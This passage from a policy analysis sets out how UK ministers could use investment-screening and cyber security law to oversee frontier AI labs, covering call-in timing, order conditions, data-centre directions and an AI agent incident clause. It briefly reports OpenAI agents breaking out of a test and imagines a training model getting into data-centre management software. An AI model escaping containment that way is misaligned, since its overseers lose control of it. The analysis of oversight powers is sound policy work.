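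However, the court also decided that awareness requires someone in the ISU to know that the trigger event has happened and to realise that it may need investigation under the Act. The case worker had not realised this in 2022. The judges reasoned that trigger events are so common that ministers could otherwise lose their powers over a deal before anyone saw a reason to look at it.

The holding company also complained that the ISU had emailed the notice only to FTDI, with a request to forward it, and that FTDI had forwarded it a day after the deadline. The judges rejected this too, because officials had reasonably believed the email would reach the holding company through FTDI.

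The ruling gives ministers more time than the six-month limit suggests, because neither a press release about a new investor in an AI lab nor a conversation between the lab and AISI starts the clock. If the ISU noticed a stake in 2025 but thought it irrelevant, and a new model later showed why it mattered, Reynolds's department might argue that the clock had not started in 2025. No court has ruled on that argument, and the lab would reply that the new model had not changed the investor's control. A company that wants certainty can notify the ISU voluntarily. Once the ISU accepts the notice, ministers have 30 working days to call in the deal or clear it permanently.

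### Deals that companies must report

A buyer must notify the government of some deals and wait for approval before completing them. This duty applies if the target carries on specified activities in the UK in any of 17 sensitive areas, which include artificial intelligence, data infrastructure and computing hardware. There is no minimum turnover. The duty covers acquisitions that cross the percentage thresholds for shares or votes, or that give the buyer enough votes to pass or block resolutions. It doesn't cover acquisitions of material influence or assets, so a buyer can license a lab's most valuable model without notifying the government.

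Under section 13, a notifiable acquisition "completed without the approval of the Secretary of State is void", so in British law the investor never became the owner of the shares. A Delaware court might decide otherwise if the lab were an American company and the contract didn't mention British approval. The buyer also risks civil and criminal penalties, according to Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*. Once ministers find out about a void deal, they have six months to either call it in or make it effective by validating it. The investor can also apply for validation, as can anyone else materially affected by the deal being void, such as a lender.

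The current AI definition covers companies that research AI, or develop products that use it, for any of three purposes: identifying or tracking people, objects or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. A frontier lab probably meets it, since labs now build and test models for security work. But the definition also covers many small software firms, and it includes no measure of how capable a model is.

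The government set out changes on 12 March 2026 in its consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*. The new AI definition would focus on companies that create or modify AI systems, and the consultation draft of the definition included work that creates or improves AI capabilities. A business that only used licensed AI for routine tasks would no longer be covered. Some respondents had asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the government did not announce one.

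The duty would expand for data centres. The present definition largely covers companies that handle data for public authorities, while the new one would cover all data centres run by third parties, and certain cloud and managed service providers. The UK Government refused respondents' request to exempt less important sites, because a small data centre can do critical work and one buyer could buy many small ones. A data centre that a lab builds and operates purely for itself might still fall outside the definition, depending on the final wording.

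These changes are not in force because they need regulations, and the government confirmed in *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* that the existing rules apply until those regulations take effect. Ministers promised to lay the regulations before Parliament during 2026 but do not appear to have done so by early December. The changes will affect only who must notify. Ministers can already call in the purchase of any qualifying company, whether or not it is in a sensitive area.

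### Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014

Had the Act existed in 2014, Google's purchase of DeepMind would have been an obvious trigger event, since an American company gained control of a British one. But ministers cannot call it in now, because the Act covers only trigger events from 12 November 2020 onwards, and the purchase took place more than six years before that. Even if the ordinary five-year limit had applied, it would have expired in 2019, before Parliament passed the Act.

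The exceptions do not apply to Google's 2014 purchase. It is not void for lack of approval, because no duty to notify existed until 2022. Ministers cannot reopen a decision on the ground that Google misled them, because they never made one under the Act. Google's continued ownership does not count as a new event either, because section 5 requires someone to gain control and Google already has it.

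### A reorganisation inside Alphabet

Suppose that on 1 June 2027 Alphabet, Google's parent, moves all the shares in DeepMind's British company to a new holding company within the group. The new company goes from owning none of the shares to owning all of them, which is a trigger event even though Alphabet remains in control. Ministers could call in the transfer until 31 May 2032, or until six months after they became aware of it if that came sooner.

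Under the current rules, Alphabet would also have to notify the government of the transfer in advance if DeepMind's activities fall within a sensitive area. The government plans to exempt some internal reorganisations from this duty. The law firm Travers Smith notes that the effect will depend on wording the government has not yet announced. According to Mondaq, the exemption would remove the duty to notify, but the reorganisation would apparently remain a trigger event that ministers could call in.

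Ministers would find it harder to show a risk. Section 1 requires the event itself to create the risk, and a new shareholder does not change what a model can do. Ministers would have a better case if the reorganisation moved DeepMind's weights or code from the British company to an American one, beyond the reach of other British powers. That transfer could be a trigger event in its own right, because the American company would gain a right to use or direct the assets.

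Google may already have done something like this when it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023. If the merger moved assets between companies in the group, the five-year limit would not expire until April 2028. Officials could find out whether it did by sending an information notice, a binding demand for documents or other information. The ISU sent several to FTDI before it called in the deal. But the six months may already have run out if ISU officials realised at the time that the merger might need investigation. And if Google already held the rights to everything DeepMind made, the merger may have transferred very little.

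### A new investor in a lab with a London office

Suppose a fund owns 20 per cent of an American lab that employs researchers in London and sells its chatbot to British customers. On 1 February 2027 the fund agrees to buy another 6 per cent, which will take its stake past the 25 per cent threshold. The lab is a qualifying entity, so the purchase will be a trigger event whatever the fund's nationality.

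The fund must notify the government only if the lab carries on the specified AI activity in the UK, so a London sales office would not be enough. Cyber security research there would probably count. But if a British subsidiary employs the researchers, the fund's lawyers might argue that the American parent, whose shares the fund is buying, does no such research in Britain itself. If they were right, the fund might not need approval. Ministers could still call in the purchase, because the parent supplies goods or services to people in the UK.

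If the fund does have to notify, the ISU must first accept the notification, which took an average of 11 working days in 2025/26, according to Goodwin. It then has 30 working days to review it. A fund that applied on 1 February would probably hear by the end of March whether ministers were calling in the purchase.

Most investments in the largest labs fall below the Act's shareholding thresholds, because a fund can put billions of pounds into a highly valued lab and receive only a few per cent of the shares. Ministers would then have to show that the fund had gained material influence, perhaps through a board seat or a veto over the lab's plans.

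### A licence of weights to a foreign buyer

In the final case, a London lab licenses a model's weights to a company in Singapore on 1 May 2027. The weights are a qualifying asset because the lab works with them in Britain. The licence gives the Singaporean company a right to use the weights, so the company has gained control of them under the Act, even though the lab still owns the model.

In a close precedent from 2026, the University of Birmingham agreed to give Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company, a licence to patent applications and know-how about making advanced chips. According to Mondaq, ministers approved the arrangement on condition that they received notice when certain rights under the licence came into use. So the Act applies to licences of knowledge, even when the buyer is from a friendly country.

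Neither company has to notify the government of the licence. If the ISU first understood the licence's significance on 1 July 2027, ministers would have until 31 December to call it in, but by then the Singaporean company would have had the weights for months and could have copied them. Officials would therefore want to hear about the negotiations in April. Ministers could make this more likely without a new Act, because section 6 allows them to extend compulsory notification to specified assets by regulations. If Parliament agreed, they could require buyers to seek approval before acquiring the weights of certain models.

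The investigation itself might fail for a model with weaker links to Britain. Suppose an American lab trains and runs a model entirely in the United States but has British customers, and licenses the weights to the same Singaporean company. The weights would still qualify as an asset, but section 21 limits ministers' power to demand information from people abroad. The Singaporean company would have to answer only if it did business in Britain, had some other listed connection, or was acquiring an asset that someone used in connection with activities in Britain. Selling to British customers from abroad may not satisfy that last test. Ministers could still question the American lab if it carried on business in the UK.

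### Training a more dangerous model

In all these cases, rights pass from one person to another. A lab can train a far more dangerous model without any such transfer. The same owners control the company before and after the training run, so nobody has gained control of a qualifying entity.

A minister might argue that the lab has gained control of a new asset, the weights. But section 9 requires a person to acquire a right or interest in the asset, and the lab has made the weights itself. Other wording in the Act also assumes that the asset exists before the deal. Section 9 compares the acquirer's use of the asset with its use "prior to the acquisition", and section 18 defines a seller as someone who has given up control. On this reading, finishing a training run is not an acquisition. No court seems to have ruled on the point, but the minister's argument would be a weak basis for an urgent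 order.

A lab's purchases for training are a better place to look for a transaction to call in. If a lab leases a British data centre for its next run, it gains a right to use land and machines, both of which are qualifying assets. Buying chips or licensing a database can also be a trigger event. It is less clear whether renting compute from a cloud company counts, because the customer may be buying a service without gaining any right over particular machines.

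Ministers would then have to connect the transaction to the danger. They could say that the lease creates a risk because it gives the lab the only cluster in Britain large enough for the run. This argument has some merit, since the Act is meant to cover what acquirers might do with what they acquire. But the lab would answer that the risk comes from its research, which it could carry on elsewhere, and that ministers were using a property transaction as a pretext to regulate AI. The ministers' argument would be stronger if the lease also gave a new owner or a foreign government access to the model.

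Ministers may find no transaction to call in at a well-established lab. If the lab already owns its chips and pays for training from its revenue, it can start a training run without signing a contract. Earlier investments in the lab may be too old to call in, or ministers may have cleared them when its models were much less capable.

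## Writing an order under the National Security and Investment Act

Under section 23 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, Reynolds has 30 working days to decide what to do about a transaction he has called in, starting on the day he gives the call-in notice to the acquirer. He can add another 45 working days if he needs them, and any further time requires the acquirer's written agreement. Before the period ends, he must either make a final order or send a final notification, which closes the case without an order. If he misses the deadline, he loses the power to make an order, and he cannot start again because each trigger event allows only one call-in notice.

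The Secretary of State needs stronger evidence as the case goes on. To issue a call-in notice, he needs only a reasonable suspicion that the deal may create a risk. To take the extra 45 days, he must reasonably believe that the deal has created a risk or would create one. To agree more time with the acquirer, or to make a final order, he must be satisfied of this on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely than not.

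Suppose that, in the earlier example of a fund buying another 6 per cent of an American lab, Reynolds calls in the purchase on 1 April 2027. The timetable might run as follows. Working days exclude weekends and bank holidays in any part of the UK, so a holiday in Northern Ireland delays a deadline in London.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday 1 April | Reynolds gives the call-in notice, and this counts as the first working day |
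| Thursday 13 May | Last day to make an order, clear the deal or take the extra 45 days |
| Monday 7 June | Reynolds demands documents from the lab and tells everyone who received the call-in notice, which stops the clock |
| Friday 25 June | He confirms that the lab has answered, and the clock restarts on Monday |
| Tuesday 10 August | The extra 45 days end (without the pause, they would have ended on 19 July) |
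| Wednesday 8 September | Final deadline, if the fund agrees to another 20 working days |

The demand on 7 June is an information notice. Reynolds can also send an attendance notice, which requires a person to come and give evidence. These notices would let officials obtain things that AISI can only request, such as the lab's own safety tests, its plans for the next training run and a record of who can reach the weights. But the questions must help Reynolds decide about the deal. A lab cannot stop the clock indefinitely by refusing to answer, because it restarts once Reynolds confirms that the deadline in the notice has passed. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published*, the government is using information requests more often, which can make cases much longer.

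In the year to March 2026, the median time from call-in notice to final order was 97 working days, or 69 by the statutory clock, which excludes pauses, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). At 97 working days, a case called in on 1 April 2027 would end on 19 August, by which time a lab might have started and finished a training run.

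### Freezing a deal during the assessment

An investor could copy a model's weights long before the assessment ends. To prevent this, Reynolds can make an interim order under section 25 at any time during the assessment. He must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate for dealing with "pre-emptive action", which means anything that might prejudice his handling of the case. He does not yet have to prove a risk to national security.

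In the fund's case, an interim order could forbid the lab from sharing technical information with the fund or letting the fund's nominee join the board. It could also appoint someone to supervise compliance and forbid recipients from disclosing the order's contents. The order ends when Reynolds clears the deal or a final order takes effect, unless he sets an earlier end date or revokes it.

An interim order is quick and requires less evidence, but a minister who used one to halt a training run would have to explain how the run could prejudice his decision about the deal. He might be able to do so if the fund was due to receive the finished weights automatically. If the lab would train the same model without the fund's money and keep the weights to itself, the run would not affect his assessment, and the order would probably be unlawful.

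### The test for a final order

Section 26 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* sets the test for a final order. Reynolds must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that a trigger event has happened or is in progress or contemplation, and that a risk to national security "has arisen from the trigger event" or would arise from it. He must also reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate to prevent, remedy or mitigate that risk. Before making the order, he must consider any representations he has received.

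Reynolds needs to show only that a risk probably exists, not that harm will probably occur. A one-in-ten chance that a hostile government will obtain a lab's weights through an investor counts as a risk if there is good evidence for it.

The words "from the trigger event" are a bigger obstacle to controlling AI research. Officials can test whether a risk comes from the deal by asking what would be different if the deal did not go ahead. If a lab's next model could help someone make a biological weapon regardless of who owns the shares, the fund's extra 6 per cent did not create that danger. But the investment could create other risks, such as giving a foreign government a way to obtain the weights or giving the fund enough influence to replace cautious managers.

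The investment might also pay for a training run that the lab could not otherwise afford. This is a minister's best argument for using the Act against the research itself. The lab would reply that another investor would have provided the money, which would be hard to rebut in a year when investors are eager to buy AI shares. Even if Reynolds blocked the investment, the lab could raise the money from several smaller investors, none of whom gained control.

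The order can require people to take or avoid specific actions, and it can appoint someone to run or supervise activities. Outside the UK, it can bind only British nationals, individuals ordinarily resident in the UK, bodies formed under British law, and anyone carrying on business in the UK. It can therefore bind a lab's London subsidiary wherever it works, and a British engineer in California. An American parent probably carries on business in the UK if it sells directly to British customers through its own London office, but may not if it leaves its British business to a subsidiary.

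A Singaporean fund with no British business is outside these categories, so Reynolds could not tell it what to do in Singapore, but he could forbid the London lab to give it anything. Some orders also bind the parties' subsidiaries and affiliates, as in the UK Government's *Acquisition of SFL Mobile Radio (Holdings) Limited by Taoglas Group Holdings Limited* (2026). This makes it harder to avoid an order by acting through another group company, but it cannot extend the order to conduct abroad that section 26 does not cover.

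### What ministers have ordered so far

Ministers blocked only eight deals between January 2022 and early September 2026, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Investment Screening* (2026). The eighth was in June 2026, when they stopped Shenzhen HYT, a partly state-owned Chinese telecommunications company, from buying the British company TTG Global Solutions. TTG supplies communications to government bodies, emergency services and critical infrastructure. Menon's *UK blocks China’s Shenzhen HYT from buying TTG Global* (2026) reported that the government was concerned about that role and about TTG's access to sensitive data.

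Some earlier blocks are more useful precedents for AI because they protected software and knowledge. In July 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. The technology had possible military as well as civilian uses, according to Paul Hastings' *UK blocks transfer of graphene assets on national security grounds*. The next month they blocked a Hong Kong company from buying Pulsic, whose software helps engineers design advanced chips, according to UK Investor's *UK government blocks Pulsic takeover by Super Orange HK*. In August 2025 they stopped a Chinese-linked joint venture from acquiring graphene technology from the British company Versarien. That order prevents the transfer and use of know-how and intellectual property as well as physical assets, according to Reuters' *UK blocks Versarien asset sale to Chinese-linked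 joint venture on security grounds*. A minister could use similar terms to stop a lab from handing over its weights.

The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022, since updated) lists orders up to April 2026, and none of their titles names a frontier lab. In the year to March 2025, the government's orders covered all 17 sensitive areas except synthetic biology and transport, so at least one order was connected with AI, but the annual report does not identify the company. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* does not include AI among the areas it lists for the following year's orders.

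Unwinding a completed deal takes much longer than stopping a proposed one. Ministers called in the FTDI purchase in November 2023 and took a year to order the sale. They did not approve a new buyer, Willow Vision, until 1 July 2026, after the holding company had lost in court, and they attached conditions covering certain payments, communications between the parties and FTDI's later activities, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. If FTDI had been an AI lab, its models could have changed several times in that time. A forced sale also cannot recover knowledge that the first buyer has taken.

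Most final orders let the deal proceed on conditions. In September 2025 the American quantum computing company IonQ received permission to buy its British competitor Oxford Ionics. The UK Government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025) required the companies to keep current and future generations of Oxford Ionics' hardware in the UK, so that independent assessors could examine it on request under government programmes or contracts. They also had to keep scientists, engineers and manufacturing capacity in the UK. The published explanation was very short and said the risk related to Oxford Ionics' leading role in quantum computing. CMS's *Navigating UK investment screening rules amidst wave of investment in quantum technologies* reports that in December ministers put conditions on another American-owned buyer, which was acquiring a maker of refrigerators for quantum computers.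 Ministers may therefore intervene in American investments in AI too, even though the United States is an ally.

Other conditions control who makes decisions. When Sichuan took over Ligeance, an aerospace company, the order removed both companies' representatives from the board of a subsidiary that did sensitive work, and put a government observer on it. For Agile Analog, a chip-design company, some directors had to pass national security vetting. Vodafone and its Emirati investor had to set up a national security committee. Dechert describes these orders and others that required security audits or government approval before a company licensed parts of a facility.

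### How often ministers intervene

The figures below come from the government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* annual report for 2024–25 and law firms' summaries of the next edition. Each reporting year ends on 31 March.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Notified deals reviewed | 1,079 | 1,220 |
| Call-in notices | 56 | 60 |
| Call-in notices for deals that nobody had notified | 7 | 6 |
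| Final notifications, closing a case without an order | 35 | 44 |
| Final orders | 17 | 9 |
| Final orders that blocked or unwound a deal | 1 | 1 |

The outcomes do not add up to the number of call-in notices because some cases run from one year into the next. The only order that blocked a deal in 2025–26 was the Versarien order, which the law firm Katten (2026) describes without naming the company. The Versarien decision came ten months before the TTG decision, although Greenberg Traurig's *UK National Security Enforcement Enters a New Phase* calls the TTG decision the first prohibition since 2022.

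Law firms also disagree about how many of the nine final orders concerned notified deals. Clifford Chance counts five, while A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?* counts six. The breakdown in Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act Annual Report 2025-26* supports six. Three orders followed mandatory notifications, one followed a voluntary notification and two followed applications to validate completed deals. The other three orders concerned deals that nobody had notified. White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) gives four call-in notices for unnotified deals, but there were 54 notices for notified deals and 60 in total, so the number must have been six.

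Paul, Weiss says around 4 per cent of filings ended in conditions or prohibition, but that is the share that ministers called in. About half of 1 per cent ended in an order (six out of 1,220 reviewed deals). Sources also disagree about the time taken. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives the median of 97 as calendar days, whereas Dechert and A&O Shearman count working days. Working days are more likely, because Clifford Chance reports a median of 122 days from notification to final order on the same measure, against 99 working days on the statutory clock. A period of 99 working days cannot fit into 122 calendar days.

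Most notified deals are routine, so the low rate of intervention does not show that ministers would hesitate over a frontier lab. The three orders on unnotified deals are more relevant to AI because they show that the ISU can find transactions itself, as it would have to do with many licences of model weights.

### Drafting conditions for an AI lab

Suppose a fund backed by a foreign state is buying 30 per cent of a British lab and will gain a seat on its board. Reynolds does not want to block the deal, because the lab needs the money. Officials might draft the following conditions:

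| Draft condition | Risk that the investment could create | Case under section 26 |
|---|---|---|
| The lab must keep its weights on systems that the fund's staff and contractors cannot enter, and an approved auditor must test those systems every year | The fund uses its position to steal the weights | Strong |
| The fund's director must leave board meetings when they turn to security or unreleased models, and a government observer may attend all meetings | The director passes on secrets or weakens security | Strong |
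| The lab must not give the fund its weights, or move them outside a list of approved countries, without the Secretary of State's consent | The fund or its government obtains a copy | Strong against the fund; for other transfers, it depends on the list |
| The lab must keep its main research team in Britain, with enough compute to run its models | The fund moves the lab's work abroad | Moderate, since a minority investor may lack the votes to do this |
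| The lab must give AISI each frontier model 30 days before release | The fund pushes the lab to release unsafe models or hide faults | Uncertain |
| The lab must not start a training run above a specified size without the Secretary of State's consent | Usually none | Weak |

A complete ban on moving weights abroad would probably fail the proportionality test if the lab served its customers from foreign data centres. The ban could put the lab out of business, when a list of approved countries would protect the weights almost as well. Ministers have used a similar list before, in a deal over fire safety devices, when they restricted marketing partnerships for networked devices to companies from approved jurisdictions, according to A&O Shearman.

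Compulsory access for AISI would be a significant improvement on voluntary testing. To justify it, Reynolds could cite the independent assessments in the Oxford Ionics order and his power to appoint someone to supervise activities. But Oxford Ionics had to allow assessment only as part of government programmes or contracts. To require a general safety test, he would need evidence that the fund made unsafe releases more likely, such as an investment agreement that tied payments to launch dates. Without it, he could still require a narrower test for hidden changes the fund might have made to the model.

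The fire safety deal is also the nearest precedent for restricting research. The order banned the development of networked device technology, so the Act can be used to stop a company working on a type of product. The ban presumably made sense because the new owner might have exploited devices installed in British buildings. In an AI case, Reynolds could stop the lab from training a model for the fund, or from starting a run whose weights the fund would receive. The lab would have good grounds to challenge a ban on all large training runs, because the danger it addressed would have existed before the fund became involved.

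A lab might accept a legally doubtful condition because a court case could delay the investment or drive the fund away. This gives ministers some bargaining power while the parties want their deal approved. They should still be able to justify each condition under section 26, since the lab may become less cooperative once it has the money.

Conditions can last for years because the Act sets no maximum duration for a final order. Reynolds must keep each order under review and can vary or revoke it. If an existing order covered a lab, he might try to add a limit on training after the lab produced a more dangerous model. Section 27, which covers variations, does not repeat the section 26 test. But a court would probably still require the new term to deal with a risk from the original transaction, because otherwise one old investment could give ministers permanent control of a lab's research.

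If an order causes a lab to lose its investor, Reynolds can give the lab loans, guarantees or other financial help under section 30, with the Treasury's consent. His predecessor gave none in 2024–25. Replacing a lost investment in an expensive AI lab could take more money than the Treasury wanted to spend, so officials should find out the cost before recommending a block.

### Penalties and challenges

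An order must give reasons, state who must comply and explain the consequences of not complying. The government must also publish a notice summarising any final order. The notice can leave out commercially sensitive information or anything whose disclosure would harm national security, so a lab's competitors may learn little about why ministers intervened.

A company that breaks an interim or final order without a reasonable excuse can be fined up to £10 million or 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, which would be more useful than a later fine if a lab were about to send its weights abroad.

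Ministers have so far been lenient with companies that complete deals without the required approval. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government identified 42 potential offences of this kind in 2025–26, imposed no penalties, and accepted assurances that the companies had taken steps to avoid repeating the mistake. That record is weak evidence of how ministers would treat a lab that deliberately disobeyed an order, since many companies that fail to notify may not know that the rules apply to them.

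A lab or investor that wants to challenge an order must normally apply for judicial review within 28 days, instead of the usual three months. The order remains in force unless the court suspends it. The government can ask the court to consider secret evidence without showing it to the company, although a security-cleared lawyer then represents the company's interests.

Courts give ministers considerable freedom in these cases. In 2024 the High Court rejected a challenge by LetterOne, an investment company with Russian founders, which ministers had ordered to sell the British broadband provider Upp. LetterOne had argued that the order was disproportionate and the process unfair. Clifford Chance's *UK High Court upholds NSIA order to divest on national security grounds* (2025) notes that the FTDI judgment, which also went in the government's favour, gives guidance on how fully ministers must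 explain their reasons.

A lab would therefore be unlikely to win by arguing that ministers had overestimated the danger of a hostile investor. It would have a better chance of overturning a general limit on its research, because even if judges accepted everything ministers said about the model, they would decide for themselves what the Act means by a risk that arises "from the trigger event".

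## Directing data centres and investigating AI agents under cyber security law

The Cyber Bill would give ministers powers they could use even when no purchase is involved. If an intrusion or fault in a company's computer systems threatened national security, a minister could order the company to take action. The operators of nearly all large data centres in Britain would have to obey these orders. A late amendment would also let the government investigate incidents in which people lose control of an AI agent.

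None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The government introduced the Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, and it reached the Lords on 17 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Peers agreed the AI clause on 26 October and gave the Bill its third reading on 2 November. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and peers were due to consider the Commons' amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on the text before the Bill can receive Royal Assent.

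Even then, much of it will not take effect immediately. Mayer Brown (2025) expected some provisions to take effect within about two months of Royal Assent. The detailed rules on security measures and incident reporting need regulations, and ministers must consult before making them.

An official who needs to act this winter therefore has only the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. They cover essential services such as energy, health, transport and drinking water, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. Regulators can inspect the providers, order them to correct poor security and fine them up to £17 million. But the regulations do not cover data centres as such or give ministers the power to direct a company.

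### Who would have to obey

The Bill calls the organisations it covers "regulated persons". Training a model does not by itself make an AI lab a regulated person, but its other activities could. The data centre thresholds below come from Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*.

| Regulated person | Test | How an AI lab could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre serving customers | Capacity of at least 1 megawatt | It rents out computing space in Britain |
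| Data centre serving only its owner | Capacity of at least 10 megawatts | It builds its own British site for training |
| Digital service provider | Runs an online marketplace, search engine or cloud service, and is not a small business | It sells businesses access to a model in a way that counts as a cloud service |
| Managed service provider | A medium or large company that manages customers' IT systems | Its agents run customers' networks under contract |
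| Critical supplier | A regulator designates it because essential or digital services depend on it | Energy companies or cloud providers rely on its model |

Any site that could train a frontier model would use far more than 10 megawatts, so a lab with its own British training centre would almost certainly be a regulated person. A lab that rents its compute would not be, so the order would go to the data centre's operator instead.

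Location is less of an obstacle for companies that sell services. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the Bill reaches some providers not established in the UK. An American lab whose agents managed British companies' networks could therefore have duties under the Bill without having a UK office.

Designation as a critical supplier is the most flexible route, but a regulator makes the decision. It must find that an incident affecting the supplier could disrupt a regulated service, and that the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or the daily life of the country or part of it. The regulator would have a much better case if several energy companies used the supplier's model to balance the electricity network than if one company used a chatbot to draft emails and could manage without it for a week.

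The Bill as introduced covered only suppliers that deal directly with a regulated organisation. A lab that sells its model to a cloud company could qualify even if it has no contract with the energy company that uses the model, because the cloud company is itself a regulated digital service provider. Smith believes that a developer could become a critical supplier even if an energy company used a model whose weights anyone can download. This is more doubtful, because the developer may have no continuing relationship with the user and provide no service that could be interrupted.

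A UK government factsheet describes mandatory cyber requirements for critical suppliers, but Mondaq explains that regulations will set their duties. Designation therefore does not immediately impose specific requirements on a supplier. Written evidence to the UK Parliament includes a complaint that critical suppliers "face designation without corresponding baseline duties". Until those regulations are in force, designating a lab might mainly bring it within a minister's power to give directions.

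### National security directions

A direction is a binding instruction to a named company. As introduced, the Bill allowed one when someone had compromised, or threatened to compromise, the network and information systems that a regulated person relies on for its regulated work. The minister also had to judge that this created a risk to national security, and that the instructions were necessary and proportionate. The minister could act before an attack succeeded, for example on good intelligence that one was coming.

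When the government introduced the Bill, it said ministers might, for example, require closer monitoring or the isolation of high-risk systems. Isolating a system can mean disconnecting it from the internet or from the rest of the company's network. A direction can therefore stop a machine from doing useful work, if that is a proportionate response to the security risk.

Ministers must normally consult the recipient before giving a direction, unless doing so would harm national security. They can also forbid the recipient to reveal the direction. That would be sensible if an attacker could learn from the disclosure which weakness officials had found, but it might also mean that a data centre has to disconnect a customer without being able to say why.

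Parliament should normally see a direction after the minister gives it, though ministers may withhold it on national security grounds. If they did, MPs would have little chance of finding out that a minister had interrupted a lab's work. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer questioned the minister when a Commons committee debated the directions clause on 10 February 2026, and that he raised his question again in a point of order two weeks later.

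Peers had related worries about other parts of the Bill. In UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones to the clause on codes of practice would have removed ministers' power to change, by regulations, the Act's rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny of a code.

Disobeying a direction carries higher penalties than an ordinary breach. As introduced, the Bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and up to £100,000 a day while a breach continued. For most security failings the upper limit was £17 million or 4 per cent of turnover. A data centre company facing a fine for disobeying a direction would probably disconnect a customer, even at the risk of a contract dispute.

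The government expanded this part of the Bill in the Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that ministers wanted the Bill's introductory overview to describe directions as available "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". This wording does not mention compromised systems. The overview creates no powers, but the change suggests that ministers wanted directions to cover a wider range of risks.

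One such risk is an untrustworthy supplier. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes said the government's amendments would create a "parallel high-risk vendor regime". He added that ministers could set up a scheme requiring companies to clear technology contracts with the Cabinet Office before signing them. If the final wording covers AI models, ministers could keep a particular model out of British power stations and hospitals without jurisdiction over its developer. The developer would lose customers but could continue training models.

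### Whether a minister could stop a training run

Suppose an American lab has rented a British data centre for a three-month training run, and intelligence officers discover that a hostile state has entered the site's network to steal the model's weights. A minister could direct the operator to disconnect the affected machines until engineers had removed the intruder. This would interrupt the run, but its purpose would be to secure the systems, so the lab would have little basis for a legal challenge unless the shutdown lasted much longer than the repair.

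Ministers would have an even stronger reason to stop the run if the model itself had caused the security failure. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in the summer of 2026, so this is no longer a remote possibility. If a model in training got into the software that manages the data centre, ministers could order the operator to isolate the whole cluster. They could probably keep the order in force until the lab showed it could contain the model, because restarting the run would recreate the risk.

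A direction would be much harder to justify if the data centre was secure but the model was dangerous. For example, tests of a partly trained version might show that it could help someone design a biological weapon. No one would have compromised the operator's systems, and better security would not change what the model could do. If a minister used a minor fault in the data centre's defences to stop the training run, they would face the mixed-motive problem, because the order would have little to do with repairing the fault.

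A model that is good at hacking falls in between. Ministers could argue that it will threaten British networks once the lab finishes it. But under the Bill as introduced, the systems at risk had to be ones that the recipient of the direction relied on, and the data centre's own systems might be safe. Directions to hospitals and energy companies to strengthen their defences would fit this wording better than a direction to stop the training. The Lords amendments may have broadened the test, so officials should check the Act's final wording before relying on either view.

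An order to disconnect might also delay training only briefly, because labs regularly save copies of a model during training in case hardware fails. A lab could send the latest copy to another data centre, perhaps abroad, and lose only a few hours of work. To prevent this, the direction would have to bar the operator from releasing the saved copy, and the minister would have to explain why keeping it in Britain was necessary for security. A direction to the British operator could not stop the lab from using a copy it already had elsewhere.

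The minister might also have to act against several companies, because a direction to one operator does not stop the lab from renting machines from another. If the lab runs its own large site in Britain, a direction can bind the lab itself, which is the closest the Bill comes to controlling a training run. Cutting off a site's electricity requires separate powers.

### The AI agent clause

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". He wanted organisations to identify and report near misses, reduce the risks AI creates across their work, and share the lessons of incidents. The government tabled the clause as an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper, the amendment should help officials understand how AI security incidents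 happen and stop them from happening again.

The clause concerns incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. It leaves important definitions to regulations, so ministers will have to decide how independently software must act to count as an agent, and whether people have lost control of an agent that does harm using permissions they gave it. They will also have to decide how much the agent must have contributed to an incident with several causes.

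After such an incident, the government could investigate what went wrong. Smith describes powers to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their models and punish those that refuse. AISI has no comparable right, so a lab that had declined to let it examine a model might have to accept a test once the model had caused an incident in a regulated service. The clause does not appear to let investigators switch off the agent or withdraw the model from other customers.

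Telecompaper reports that the government also committed to sharing information under the Bill only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. An American lab might still worry that secrets it gave a British inspector would reach European regulators, but it would have less reason to fear that they would reach China.

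The clause covers only some of the ways AI could contribute to a cyber-attack. If criminals use an agent to break into a hospital and the agent follows their instructions, the hospital must report the attack, but the AI clause may not apply because nobody has lost control of the agent. In late November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions suffered an attack that Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled. The Bill's security duties would not have applied to the department. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, ministers planned an amendment requiring a review of whether to cover government services.

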